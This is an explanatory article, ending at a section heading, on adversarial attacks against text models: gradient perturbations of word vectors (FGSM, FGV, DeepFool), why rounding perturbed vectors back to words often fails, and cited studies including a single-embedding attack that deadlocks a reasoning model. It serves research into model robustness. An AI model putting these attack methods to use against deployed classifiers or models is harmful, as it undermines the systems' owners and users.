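# Turning adversarial changes to word vectors back into words: substitution, removal and insertion attacks on text models

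## Word vectors, gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a text model tries to change a piece of writing so that the model misclassifies it but a human reader would still classify it correctly. Many of these attacks start from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. An attacker with access to the vectors can calculate which small change to them would most damage the model's prediction. However, the changed vectors almost never correspond to actual words, and the attacker can submit only words. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several ways to turn these changes back into readable text. Some methods substitute the word with the nearest vector, while others choose the word that lies in the most harmful direction or has the largest calculated effect. Others delete or add words. All of this work combines standard text classification methods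 with attacks that researchers first developed against image classifiers.

### Words as vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and an average of about 1.25 tokens per word. According to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025, has one of 201,088. Bigger models do not need bigger vocabularies. All nine models in Meta's OPT family have the same 50,272 tokens, although they range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Many classifiers in the attack literature use whole words as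 tokens.

The model stores a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It learns these numbers during training, and words that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) estimates that each vector in current large language models has roughly a thousand to ten thousand coordinates. To process a text, the model looks up each token's vector, stacks the vectors into a table with one row per token, and does arithmetic on that table from then on.

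Two coordinates are enough to follow the calculations by hand. Suppose that a vocabulary contains only five words, any of which could fill the gap in the review "a ___ film", and that a classifier judges the review from the vector (a, b) of that one word. It computes the score 2a + b − 2.6 and labels the review positive if the score is above zero. The vectors here are invented:

| Word | Vector (a, b) | Score | Distance from "good" | Cosine with "good" |
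|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| decent | (0.8, 1.3) | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.973 |
| fair | (0.6, 0.7) | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| dull | (−0.5, 0.5) | −3.1 | 1.58 | 0 |
| awful | (−2.0, 1.5) | −5.1 | 3.04 | −0.141 |

The last two columns give the usual measures of how close two vectors are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. From "good" to "decent" it is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It starts from the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The dot product is biased by the vectors' lengths, as Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*, so cosine similarity divides it by both lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite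 directions) to 1 (the same direction), with 0 for a right angle.

The closest word can depend on which of the two measures is used. The nearest neighbour of "good" is "decent" by distance but "fair" by cosine, because the vector for "fair" points in almost the same direction as the one for "good" but is shorter. The classifier labels "decent" positive and "fair" negative, so the choice of measure can determine whether an attacker's substitution works.

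### Scores, loss and gradients

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews or spam and legitimate mail. The lecture slides *Logistic Regression* divide such a classifier into a numerical representation of the input, a function that turns it into class probabilities, a measure of error, and a procedure for reducing that error in training. In the toy model, the word vector is the representation. The usual function for two classes is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50%. The score of 0.4 for "good" gives a 60% probability that the review is positive, and the score of −5.1 for "awful" gives 0.6%.

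The loss measures the model's error. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For "good", with "positive" as the correct label, the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a less confident one. If the model had given "positive" a probability of only 10%, the loss would have been 2.3.

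A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each coordinate increases. The gradient of the toy score is (2, 1), so raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising b by the same amount raises it by 0.01. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so an attacker who wants the model to reject "good" moves the word's vector in the opposite direction, along (−2, −1).

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss rather than the gradient of the score. At "good" the loss gradient is (−0.80, −0.40), which also points along (−2, −1) because the loss of a positive review rises as its score falls. In training, developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjust them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss. Both gradients can be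 computed with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network.

The toy score is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and predicts the effect of a step of any length exactly. In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so it predicts the effect of a small step well but that of a long step less reliably. Conclusions from the toy model may therefore not carry over to a large one.

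### Adversarial examples in images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs to which an attacker has added a small, deliberately worst-case change, called a perturbation, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In their best-known demonstration, they changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a network that names the object in a picture, then classified the panda as a gibbon. The picture looked the same to the eye, and its true label, the class that a competent human would assign, had not changed.

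Goodfellow and his co-authors explain adversarial examples as the effect of many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, and let m be the average size of a weight. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the output the wrong way, the output shifts by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. For a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its helpful and harmful contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Attacks built on that assumption take very little computation, and their success is good evidence for it.

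*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can calculate its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. This is closer to the position of someone attacking a commercial service, whose owner usually keeps the parameters private. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that different models often misclassify the same adversarial example, so an attacker can use a white-box attack to compute one on their own model and then try it on a hidden one. The three methods that follow need gradients, so they are white-box attacks.

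### Three ways to compute the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function replaces positive numbers with +1 and negative ones with −1, so every coordinate moves by the same amount ε. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, this is the most damaging step that can be predicted from the gradient. The prediction is exact for logistic regression, a simple type of model that includes the toy classifier. When one such model was used to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a sign step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method needs little enough computation that developers can also use it for defence, by training models on attacked inputs with their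 correct labels (adversarial training).

With ε = 0.2, the sign step subtracts 0.2 from both coordinates of the vector for "good". The result, (0.8, 0.8), has a score of −0.2, so the classifier now labels the review negative.

Taking the sign discards information, since a coordinate with a steep slope moves no further than one with a shallow slope. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, kept the slopes and scaled them:

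x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

They called this fast gradient value (FGV); it is also called the fast gradient value method (FGVM). On images, they found that the sign step spread its changes over almost the whole picture, including the background, whereas the gradient step concentrated them and did less damage to the visible structure. The formulas imply that, on text, a sign step similarly shifts the vector of nearly every word by the same amount, while a gradient step puts most of the change into the words on which the prediction depends. With ε = 0.25, the gradient step moves "good" to (0.8, 0.9), which scores −0.1.

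Both methods leave the attacker to guess ε. Too small a value fails to change the prediction, and too large a value distorts the input more than necessary. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), calculates the step length instead. It looks for the shortest route to the decision boundary, the set of points at which the classifier is undecided between two classes. For a linear classifier with score f(x) and gradient w, that route runs at right angles to the boundary, and the step is

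r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For "good", f(x) is 0.4 and ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5, so r = (−0.16, −0.08). The new point, (0.84, 0.92), has a score of exactly zero. To get across the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the step by a small factor, 1.02 in the original experiments. This overshoot takes "good" to about (0.837, 0.918), with a score of −0.008.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current point, steps to the estimated boundary, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the boundary for every other class and steps towards the nearest one. The attacker should start from an input that the model classifies correctly. Otherwise, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns, crossing the nearest boundary might correct the mistake.

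Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the length of each perturbation relative to the length of the image. On GoogLeNet the average was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for the sign method, although DeepFool took about ten times as long to compute. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because they gave the sign method a single ε for a whole dataset, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images, while DeepFool fitted its step to each image. They also measured Euclidean length, which only DeepFool minimises. In the toy model, where both methods can use the smallest step that works, the lengths are nearly equal, at 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.19 for the sign step.

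DeepFool also does not always find the shortest perturbation. Its inventors acknowledged they could not guarantee this, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) showed that DeepFool's perturbations often do not meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest perturbation must.

### Why text is different

An attacker who has perturbed an image has little left to do. Every combination of allowed pixel values, usually the whole numbers from 0 to 255, is a valid image, and rounding to the nearest allowed value moves a pixel by at most half a step. By contrast, a text model with 201,088 tokens has at most 201,088 valid vectors for each position in a text, and the points between them do not correspond to any token. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in an attack on a classifier of movie reviews. It attributes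 the problem to the lookup that turns words into numbers, which is not a smooth function, so a change to the numbers does not translate into a change to the words.

Word vectors are easy to attack. A 70-word review with 1,000 coordinates per word gives the attacker 70,000 numbers to adjust, and small changes to them can add up just as they do across the pixels of an image. Finding a text that produces the changed numbers is the difficult part.

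Every change to a text is also large enough to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) observe that readers easily spot a replaced word, and that the replacement may break the grammar or change the meaning so much that a person would no longer give the original label. Replacing "good" with "awful" in the toy review lowers the score from 0.4 to −5.1, but the new review really is negative, so the lower score is correct. The change also introduces a grammatical error, "a awful film". A successful substitution has to change the model's prediction without changing the true label.

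The perturbed vectors in the toy example meet the first of these requirements, since the classifier labels all three negative. The sign step produced (0.8, 0.8), the gradient step (0.8, 0.9) and DeepFool (0.837, 0.918). None of these matches the vector of any of the five words.

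## Why a perturbed vector is usually not a word

In real models too, a perturbed vector almost never matches a word, even though computers store numbers only to limited precision. A vector with 1,000 coordinates of 16 bits each can take about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ values, and at most a few hundred thousand of them belong to tokens. An attacker who needs text therefore has to choose a word to replace the perturbed vector.

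The obvious candidate is the nearest word. Rounding, or nearest-neighbour projection, replaces a perturbed vector v with the word whose own vector E(t) lies closest to it:

t* = argmin ‖v − E(t)‖, over all words t in the vocabulary

Rounding also has uses outside attacks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a search for hidden concepts in image generators that generates new vectors from old ones. The new vectors usually match no vocabulary entry, so the search rounds each one before testing it. *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines a privacy method that adds random noise to each word's vector and publishes the word the result rounds to. Its analysis applies equally to perturbations that an attacker computes.

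### Cells

Rounding divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells, one for each word, and every point in a cell rounds to that cell's word. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a Voronoi cell as the set of points at least as close to one token's vector as to any other's. A point on the boundary of a cell has two or more nearest words.

The boundary between two words is flat and crosses the line joining them at its midpoint, at a right angle. A point belongs to a word's cell if it lies on that word's side of the boundary with every other word. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore describes a token's cell with one linear inequality for each other token, or 201,087 inequalities for a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

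A text has one vector at each position, and each vector rounds separately. The text stays the same as long as every vector stays in its own cell. (The converse is not quite true. A tokenizer can often split the same string in more than one way, so several combinations of cells may spell the same text.)

### The half-distance condition

Let w be the vector of the original word, p the perturbation and x the vector of some other word, and write d = x − w for the difference between the two words. The perturbed vector w + p is at distance ‖p‖ from the original word and ‖p − d‖ from the other one. Rounding prefers the other word if

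‖p − d‖² < ‖p‖²

Expanding the left side gives ‖p‖² − 2p·d + ‖d‖², and cancelling ‖p‖² leaves

p·d > ½‖d‖²

The dot product p·d equals ‖p‖‖d‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction of the other word. Dividing the condition by ‖d‖ gives ‖p‖cos θ > ½‖d‖, the form that Asghar and colleagues prove. The left side is the distance that the perturbation moves the vector towards the other word, which must be more than half the distance between the two words.

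Since a cosine is never larger than 1, p must be more than half as long as d. This holds for every other word, so a perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest one cannot change the word, whatever its direction.

A longer perturbation can change the word, but only if it points the right way. In the toy vocabulary, the nearest word to "good" is "decent", at a distance of 0.36, so the half-distance is 0.18. A sign step with ε = 0.15 moves "good" from (1.0, 1.0) to (0.85, 0.85). The step is 0.21 long, which exceeds 0.18, and it lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.05, so the classifier now labels the review negative. Yet the step fails the test for every other word:

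| Other word | d | p·d | ½‖d‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.015 | 0.065 |
| fair | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| dull | (−1.5, −0.5) | 0.300 | 1.250 |
| awful | (−3.0, 0.5) | 0.375 | 4.625 |

The point (0.85, 0.85) rounds back to "good". The perturbed vector fools the classifier, but turning it back into text gives the original review, which the classifier still labels positive.

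By the same calculation, the score turns negative once ε exceeds 0.133, but the vector enters the cell of "fair" only once ε exceeds 0.179. Any sign step between those two values changes the model's label but rounds back to "good". The gradient step and the DeepFool step from the previous section also round back to "good". Only the sign step with ε = 0.2 rounds to a different word, "fair", which the classifier labels negative.

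Direction matters more as the number of coordinates grows. Asghar and colleagues show that the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. For n = 300, the standard deviation is about 0.06. A random perturbation whose cosine with the direction of a given word is 0.06 would have to be about 17 times as long as half the distance to that word to reach the cell boundary on that side. A gradient is not random, but it is computed from the loss without information about where the other words are, so it is not directed toward any of them. In a large vocabulary, a word is more likely to lie in roughly the right direction, but most such words are far away.

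### Distances between words in real vocabularies

How often perturbations vanish depends on the size of attackers' perturbations relative to the distances between words. Asghar and colleagues measured half the distance from each of 5,000 random words to its nearest neighbour in several older, widely used sets of word vectors. For vectors with 300 coordinates, the average was 2.90 in GloVe trained on Wikipedia, 1.49 in fastText and 0.76 in Word2Vec. These sets use different scales, so each figure is useful mainly for comparison with perturbations of the same vectors.

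Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, made that comparison for BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's BERT language model. They measured the distance from each of its 30,522 tokens to the nearest other token, defining distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. This definition suits perturbations that, like the sign step, limit the change to each coordinate. The median distance was 0.106 and the smallest was 0.030. The perturbations in their experiments changed each coordinate by at most 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the smallest distance and 1–2% of the median.

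The half-distance rule also holds for this measure if the rounding uses it too. No perturbation below 0.015 could then change any token in BERT-tiny's vocabulary, and 0.015 is more than seven times the largest perturbation that Zhang and colleagues used. However, they also certified that in 95 of 100 test cases, no perturbation up to 0.002 could change the model's judgement of whether a sentence was positive or negative. So although the cells are large compared with these perturbations, an attack would usually need a larger perturbation to change BERT-tiny's prediction.

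*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a toy classifier with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. Its perturbation limit of 0.0001 per coordinate was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. According to the paper, such distances don't directly measure how hard an attack is, because a substitution changes one position while a perturbation can change all of them at once.

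An effective perturbation can be so small at each word mainly because it is spread over many words. If a perturbation of fixed total length is spread evenly over T words, each word's vector moves by that length divided by √T. In a 70-word review, each vector moves about an eighth as far as a single word's vector would have to move alone. These small changes add up in the model's output, but rounding treats each word separately and so removes them.

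### Perturbations that round back to the original text

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, counted how many tokens change when perturbed word vectors are rounded back to tokens. They were studying how a model learns a series of tasks one after another, and they used Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta with about three billion parameters. They took texts from six tasks, ranging from detecting anger in tweets to summarising news articles, and moved the word vectors one gradient step in the direction that raised the loss, keeping the total length of each perturbation to at most 0.1. Then they rounded every vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity.

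No token changed in any of the six tasks. There were no near misses either, as the original token's cosine similarity was always at least 0.073 higher than that of the next closest token. The average movement per token was 0.0075 for the tweets in the anger task and 0.0013 for the news articles, as expected if longer texts spread a perturbation more thinly.

In a separate test, gradient attacks on the vectors nevertheless cut the average score of a model trained on the six tasks without any protective method from 53.15 to 32.34. The score combines accuracy on the classification tasks with overlap with a reference text on the writing tasks. Because the token counts and these scores come from different experiments, Liu and colleagues did not show directly that the most damaging perturbations round back to the original tokens. They also rounded by cosine, which can give a different result from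 rounding by distance. In the toy model, the sign step with ε = 0.2 shortens the vector without changing its direction, so it rounds to "fair" by distance but back to "good" by cosine.

Larger models respond to changes within a cell too. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusted the word vectors of prompts to make chatbots' answers safer. It tested five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The method adds random noise to a prompt's vectors, measures how this changes the harmfulness score that OpenAI's moderation service gives the answer, and uses the results to estimate which way to move the vectors. On 2,000 prompts written to elicit harmful answers, the service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's original answers and none after the adjustment, which took one step on average. The number also fell to zero for three other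 models, and from 278 to 59 for the smallest, Gemma 3 1B.

In every case, the adjusted vectors rounded back to the original prompt, so a model could give a dangerous answer to one set of vectors and a harmless answer to another that corresponded to the same text. Saglam and Kalogerias explain the rounding partly by the size of the cells. A vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens is very sparse in a space of 1,152 or more dimensions, so a small step rarely reaches a boundary. But the result is also partly due to their method, which is designed to stay close to the prompt. It fixes the length of each step and pulls the vectors back if their direction drifts too far from the original.

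Their experiments concern defence. When they tried instead to move the vectors to make the answers more harmful, the answers did not become meaningfully worse. They suggest that safety training leaves a wide region around an ordinary prompt in which the model keeps refusing, and that small random probes cannot get outside it. The experiments are good evidence that large models are sensitive to changes inside a cell, but not that every harmful behaviour can be produced there.

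### Many vectors, one text

If many vectors round to the same text, a reader cannot tell from the text which of them produced it. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how far this ambiguity goes using continuous prompts, which are short sequences of vectors that developers train with gradients and place in front of a model's input, leaving the model unchanged. A continuous prompt can make a general language model perform a particular task, but it is a table of numbers, so a natural way to interpret it is to round it to words.

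Khashabi and colleagues first proved that infinitely many vectors round to each word. Their argument works for any distance metric. Let D be the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour, and take any point less than D/2 from the word. Every other word is at least D from the original word, so by the triangle inequality it is more than D/2 from the point. The original word is therefore the closest to every point within D/2 of it, and there are infinitely many such points.

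The proof does not establish that vectors in the same cell can do different things, so they tested that by experiment. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks, such as judging movie reviews and sorting news by topic. They also collected 62 texts that had nothing to do with these tasks. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large collection of text. For each combination, they started from the vectors of the unrelated text and trained them to minimise

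task loss + γ × distance from the text's vectors

where the distance is the squared Euclidean distance per token, and γ, which they set to 0.01, controls how strongly the training pulls the prompt back towards the text. For comparison they trained prompts of the same length with γ = 0, which were free to go anywhere.

| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt held near unrelated text | Word overlap after rounding |
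|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Question types (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Except on TREC, the rounded prompts overlapped with the unrelated texts by at least 94%, usually differing by one word at most, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less relative to the free prompts. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy even though it rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, which rounded to a line of code for keeping a number within limits, rated movie reviews about as well as a free prompt did.

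Khashabi and colleagues also held the prompts near accurate descriptions of the task, but the average loss of accuracy was about the same as with the unrelated texts, roughly 1.5%. Larger models lost less accuracy. On the two-class movie reviews, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to keep near a chosen text. When only four tokens could be adjusted, the overlap fell below 60%, so the vectors had to leave their cells to do the task.

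The rounding rule in the paper's experiment does not fit the proof, because it selects the word with the highest dot product, which is not a distance and favours long vectors. In the toy vocabulary, the dot product of "good" with itself is 2.0, but with "decent" it is 2.1, so the rule would turn "good" into "decent" even without a perturbation. However, training kept the prompts close to the texts in Euclidean distance, and the high overlap shows that the rule returned nearly all of the intended words.

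These results mean that an attacker's rounded text may not show what the vector did or have the same effect. Khashabi and colleagues similarly warn that searching for a prompt by adjusting vectors can produce vectors that perform the task well but round to fluent text about something else. The only way to find out whether a rounded text works is to run the model on it.

### When rounding gives a different word

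Even when a perturbation is large enough to leave the cell, the nearest word may not have the same effect on the classifier. Suppose an attack moves "good" to (0.7, 1.1), where the score is −0.1 and the classifier labels the review negative. The nearest word is now "decent", which scores 0.3, so rounding changes the label back to positive. The perturbed vector was only 0.04 from the decision boundary, and rounding moved it 0.22, back across the boundary.

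A large rounding error does not always undo an attack. The vector that the sign step produces, (0.8, 0.8), also moves by 0.22 when it is rounded to "fair", but this takes it further from the boundary. However, an attacker cannot rely on the effect surviving if the rounding error is larger than the vector's tolerance, which is the distance it can move in any direction and still work.

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to keep a model writing out its reasoning instead of finishing with an answer. The attack worked when they fed the vector directly to the model. When they replaced it with the nearest token, the attack loss returned to about its level before training. They concluded that this replacement usually changed the vector by more than the attack could tolerate.

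They tested the explanation by training two such vectors independently and evaluating points along the line between them. The loss stayed low near either end, so the vectors did tolerate small changes. After rounding, the loss was high everywhere along the line, including at both ends. Adding random noise during training should make a vector tolerate larger changes, but the rounded version failed at every noise level. Training itself still succeeded with noise of standard deviation 0.2, about ten times the spread of the numbers in the model's own word vectors. Measuring distance by cosine similarity, or by the sum of the differences in each coordinate, did not help.

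Rounding a perturbed vector may also produce a word that has little to do with the original. Asghar and colleagues found that when they added random noise to word vectors, rounding almost always returned either the original word or one outside its 100 nearest neighbours. In one example, a short medical note, "patient", "clinic" and "medication" stayed the same, but "depression" became "evanston", "weekly" became "quiz" and "and" became "deadlock". A few replacements were closer, such as "poplar" for "oak".

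They explain the pattern with a map of the United States. If you move a resident of Kansas a random distance and find the nearest state, you will often get one of Kansas's neighbours. A resident of Hawaii will probably end up in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii, and a move long enough to change the nearest state could end almost anywhere on the mainland. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every word is as isolated as Hawaii. Its nearest neighbour is far away, but the second-nearest and even the hundredth-nearest are only slightly further, so noise large enough to change the word is only slightly more likely to produce the closest neighbour than one of the others. An attacker's perturbation is less random than noise because it follows the gradient, but it has to cross the same empty space to reach another word.

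## Rounding to the nearest word

Rounding can still produce an adversarial text if the perturbation is large enough to move some vectors out of their cells. In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), Gong, Wang and colleagues perturbed word vectors with methods from image research and rounded the results to words. They reported that the resulting texts fooled a classifier although only a few words had changed, in many cases just one. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it, explaining that it lacked "some crucial details" and that they would submit a full version later. Other researchers have since repeated the attack and got much poorer results.

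### From text to vectors and back

The attack has four steps:

1. Look up the vector of every word in the text. Gong and his co-authors used a GloVe set with 300 coordinates per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.
2. Compute the gradient and perturb the vector at every position, using the sign step, the gradient step or DeepFool.
3. Round each perturbed vector to the nearest word.
4. Run the classifier on the new text.

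This GloVe set has about 2.2 million entries, and comparing every perturbed vector with all of them would take a long time. The attack therefore uses an approximate search, which checks only the most promising parts of the vocabulary. The search sometimes returns a nearby word instead of the nearest one, but this matters little because the attacker tests the finished text anyway.

The bigger weakness is that the attacker calculates the perturbation in the second step as if the classifier would receive the perturbed vectors themselves, and considers real words only in the third.

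Gong and colleagues describe rounding as "strong denoising" because it removes small perturbations. Only the few positions where the vector has moved a long way still contribute to the attack after rounding, so the attack needs much larger steps than it would to fool the classifier without rounding.

### How the step size chooses the word

In the toy vocabulary, the sign step subtracts ε from both coordinates of "good". As ε grows, the perturbed vector travels along a straight line and passes through the cells of several words:

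| Sign step ε | Word after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.179 | good | 0.4 |
| 0.179 to 0.865 | fair | −0.7 |
| 0.865 to 6.75 | dull | −3.1 |
| above 6.75 | awful | −5.1 |

Steps of 0.15, 0.3 and 1.0 therefore give "good", "fair" and "dull". "Decent" is the nearest neighbour of "good", but it never appears because its second coordinate is higher than that of "good" and the sign step lowers both coordinates.

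All three replacements make the classifier label the review negative, but they are not equally useful to an attacker. A reader might still count "a fair film" as mild praise. "A dull film" is a negative review, so the classifier's new label is correct. The step has to be long enough to change the word but short enough to keep the true label. This is harder in a real text, because one value of ε has to suit every word, and some words are farther from their neighbours than others.

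Rounding is a particular problem for DeepFool because the method keeps its perturbations as short as possible. For "good", the DeepFool step has to be 1.42 times its calculated length before the vector rounds to "fair", compared with a factor of 1.02 in the image experiments.

### Accuracy before and after rounding

A sign step of ε moves every coordinate by ε, so in 300 dimensions its length is ε√300. Each word's vector moves about 4.3 with ε = 0.25 and about 6.9 with ε = 0.40. Both lengths exceed the average half-distance of 2.90 that Asghar and colleagues measured in a different set of GloVe vectors. This rough comparison suggests that both steps were long enough to leave a typical cell if they pointed towards another word.

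Gong and colleagues tested a convolutional neural network, a type of classifier that detects short, telling sequences of words, on IMDB film reviews and Reuters news stories. Without an attack, its accuracy was 87.87% on IMDB and 98.54% on Reuters-2, a set of stories on two topics.

| Texts | Sign step ε | Accuracy on perturbed vectors | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.25 | 12.13% | 67.70% |
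| IMDB | 0.40 | 12.13% | 13.34% |
| Reuters-2 | 0.25 | 1.46% | 96.80% |

On the IMDB vectors, accuracy was 12.13% at every step size in the experiment, which equals the classifier's original error rate. The attack probably flipped every prediction rather than leaving some reviews unaffected, because with only two classes, flipping them all would turn exactly the original mistakes into correct answers. Accuracy on Reuters-2 also equals the original error rate. The attack presumably treated the classifier's own predictions as the labels, since using the true labels would have pushed the mistaken predictions further from the truth instead of correcting them.

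After rounding, the texts flipped about 27% of the IMDB predictions at ε = 0.25 and about 98% at ε = 0.40, assuming that rounding preserved the attack equally often for reviews the classifier originally got right and those it got wrong. On Reuters-2, they flipped only about 2% at ε = 0.25, although the perturbed vectors had apparently flipped every prediction. News stories tend to repeat words that are specific to their topic, which may be why replacing some of them had so little effect.

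A step of 0.25 was more than long enough to fool the IMDB classifier when the perturbed vectors were fed in directly. The extra length at 0.40 was needed only for the changes to survive rounding. We can't tell from accuracy alone how many words the longer step changed, because a perturbation of length 6.9 at every position could change one word or most of them.

### "TahitiNut" and "7/10"

In one published example of a poor replacement, the attack changed "cliché" to "TahitiNut" in a film review. A reader would probably still recognise the reviewer's opinion from the rest of the text, but would immediately notice that something was wrong.

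In another review, the attack changed the rating "4/10" to "7/10". GloVe stores each rating as a single entry, so rounding can swap them like any other words. The new text reads well, but the rating sums up the reviewer's opinion of the film. The change suggests a favourable review instead of an unfavourable one, so a reader might well label the altered text differently. The paper reports that the classifier's label changed from 1 to 0 without stating which number means "positive". It is therefore unclear whether the classifier was fooled or followed the new rating.

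### Word Mover's Distance

Gong and colleagues used Word Mover's Distance (WMD) to judge the quality of their texts, and concluded that WMD and quality were closely related. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) introduced WMD in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* to compare documents that express similar things in different words. It treats each text as a collection of weights located at its words' vectors, and measures how far the weights of one text have to be moved to match those of the other.

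The calculation begins by removing stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "in". Each remaining word receives a weight equal to its share of the text. The distance is then

WMD = min Σ T(i, j) · ‖E(i) − E(j)‖

where T(i, j) is the amount of weight that moves from word i in one text to word j in the other, and the sum runs over all pairs of words. The minimum is over all ways of moving the weights that empty the first text and exactly fill the second.

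One of Kusner's examples compares "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" with "The President greets the press in Chicago". Each sentence has four content words, each with a weight of 0.25. The plan with the shortest total distance moves "Obama" to "President", "speaks" to "greets", "media" to "press" and "Illinois" to "Chicago", for a total of 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 1.07. A sentence about a band giving a concert in Japan is further from the sentence about the President, at 1.63. Counting shared words would not reveal this difference, because neither the Obama sentence nor the band sentence shares any content words with the sentence about the President.

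When an attack replaces a single word, every other weight can stay where it is. In a text with n counted words, the formula reduces to

WMD = ‖E(new) − E(old)‖ / n

A long text therefore makes any single replacement look small. Dividing the values that Gong and colleagues report by the share of words that changed implies that "cliché" moved a distance of about 6.3 and "4/10" about 3.3. In a review with 200 counted words, these replacements would have a WMD of about 0.032 and 0.017. A faithful paraphrase in which every word moved by 3.3 would have a WMD of 3.3, or 200 times that of changing the "4/10" rating.

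For texts of equal length, the formula also treats changing the rating as about half as large an edit as inserting "TahitiNut", although changing the rating does more to change the review's verdict. So a low WMD shows that an attack left most of the text unchanged or moved word vectors only a short distance, but it does not show that the new words make sense or that the true label is the same.

Kusner and colleagues did not design the measure for this purpose. They tested it by classifying documents by the most similar documents in a training set, and it beat all seven alternatives on six of eight collections. But only one of the eight, a set of tweets, had sentiment labels. The Amazon reviews, for instance, were labelled by type of product, such as books or kitchen goods. A measure can match reviews of the same type of product very well without separating those that praise the product from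 those that don't.

### Nearby vectors and similar words

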